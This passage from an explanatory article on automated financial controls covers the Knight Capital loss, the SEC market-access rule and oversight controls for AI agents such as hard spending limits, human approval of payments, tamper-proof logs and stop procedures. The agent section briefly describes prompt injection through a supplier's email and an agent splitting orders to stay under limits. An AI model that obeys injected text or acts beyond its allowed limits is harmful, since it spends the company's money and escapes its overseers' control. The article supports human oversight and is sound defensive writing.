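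Knight had human oversight. Staff could watch the firm's positions on a monitoring system, but it issued no automatic alerts. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff later made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

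The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker's systems to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before they trade. The systems must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, must keep direct control over them and must regularly review whether they work. Its chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

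If software had stopped further orders when the account reached $2 million, Knight could hardly have lost $460 million. Nobody would have had to notice anything that morning, though people would have had to choose the limit beforehand and test that it blocked orders.

### Controls on agents

AI agents that carry out many steps raise the same problem at a slower pace. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps. Asking someone to approve all 50 would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

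Suppose the company uses an agent to keep its offices supplied with furniture. The agent checks stock, emails suppliers, places orders and prepares payments. Four controls would provide most of the oversight.

The first is a limit on what the agent can do. It might be allowed to order only from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 per order and $20,000 a day, with no access to suppliers' bank details. The daily limit caps how much it can spend by splitting a large order into small ones. The purchasing system should enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Emett and colleagues warn that outsiders can manipulate a model through crafted prompts. A supplier's email, for example, could contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the company. They also warn that agents add risks of their own, including excessive freedom to act.

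Any step the company can't undo belongs in Tier 3. The agent can prepare a payment, but a person has to approve it before the money leaves. The agent can also draft emails without approval, but a person has to approve sending one that commits the company to a three-year contract.

The company also needs to log what the agent read, what it did and which version of the model it used, and to store the log where the agent can't change it. Staff can then trace a wrong order back to the email that caused it. But a log prevents nothing unless a person or program acts on it, as Knight's 97 emails show, so the more urgent entries should trigger alerts or stop the agent automatically.

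Finally, somebody must be able to stop the agent. A useful stop procedure cancels actions already in the queue and withdraws the agent's access to other systems, since closing a chat window may do neither. Staff should practise the procedure and know which earlier version to restore, though restoring it won't recover a payment already made. Emett and colleagues recommend rollback plans for prompts and other settings, and simulated tests of any change to how an agent directs work.

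These controls limit the damage from errors but don't prevent all of them. The agent could order $4,900 of unnecessary chairs four times a day and stay within its limits, spending $98,000 over a five-day week. Checking orders against stock each week would probably reveal this. The daily limit should therefore depend on how much the company can afford to lose before the next check.

### How far will the shift go?

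KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), a report on a December conference panel, predicted a "gradual shift" from heavy reliance on human review to more automated controls as confidence in AI grows. At the panel, Alphabet's controller, Amie Thuener, outlined the five approaches, including human review, that COSO would publish two months later. In one use already in operation, AI agents audit every employee expense report, where people had previously checked small samples.

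By July 2026 the shift had not gone far in financial reporting, and the finance leaders in KPMG's report still wanted a human in the loop for almost all uses. This is consistent with the prediction, since companies had had only seven months to build up evidence and persuade their auditors. The disagreement is over what would justify removing a reviewer. Those who favour automation can point out that software checks every item and doesn't get tired, while people miss many errors. FEI's framework is meant to let companies automate more as their systems prove reliable. Those who want to keep reviewers can argue that a company may mistake agreement between similar models for proof of reliability, and that an auditor can question a reviewer about her reasons more easily than a model.

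Automation is easiest to justify for high-volume work whose results can be checked in another way. Once the company has measured the software's error rate, a clerk has little reason to approve every invoice match that also passes a fixed rule and a later comparison with the supplier's statement. A credit-loss estimate is harder to check, because a second model may share the first one's assumption about the economy and no rule can supply the right figure. People should keep making that judgement even if software does most of the preparation.

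Under either view, people set the system's objectives and decide how many errors are tolerable and what it may do alone. They establish the right answers for the test set, approve changes to limits, and investigate when the checks disagree. FEI's framework includes a process for resolving such outliers. Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off and the knowledge to do it safely. At a public company, management's yearly assessment has to include controls that consist entirely of software.
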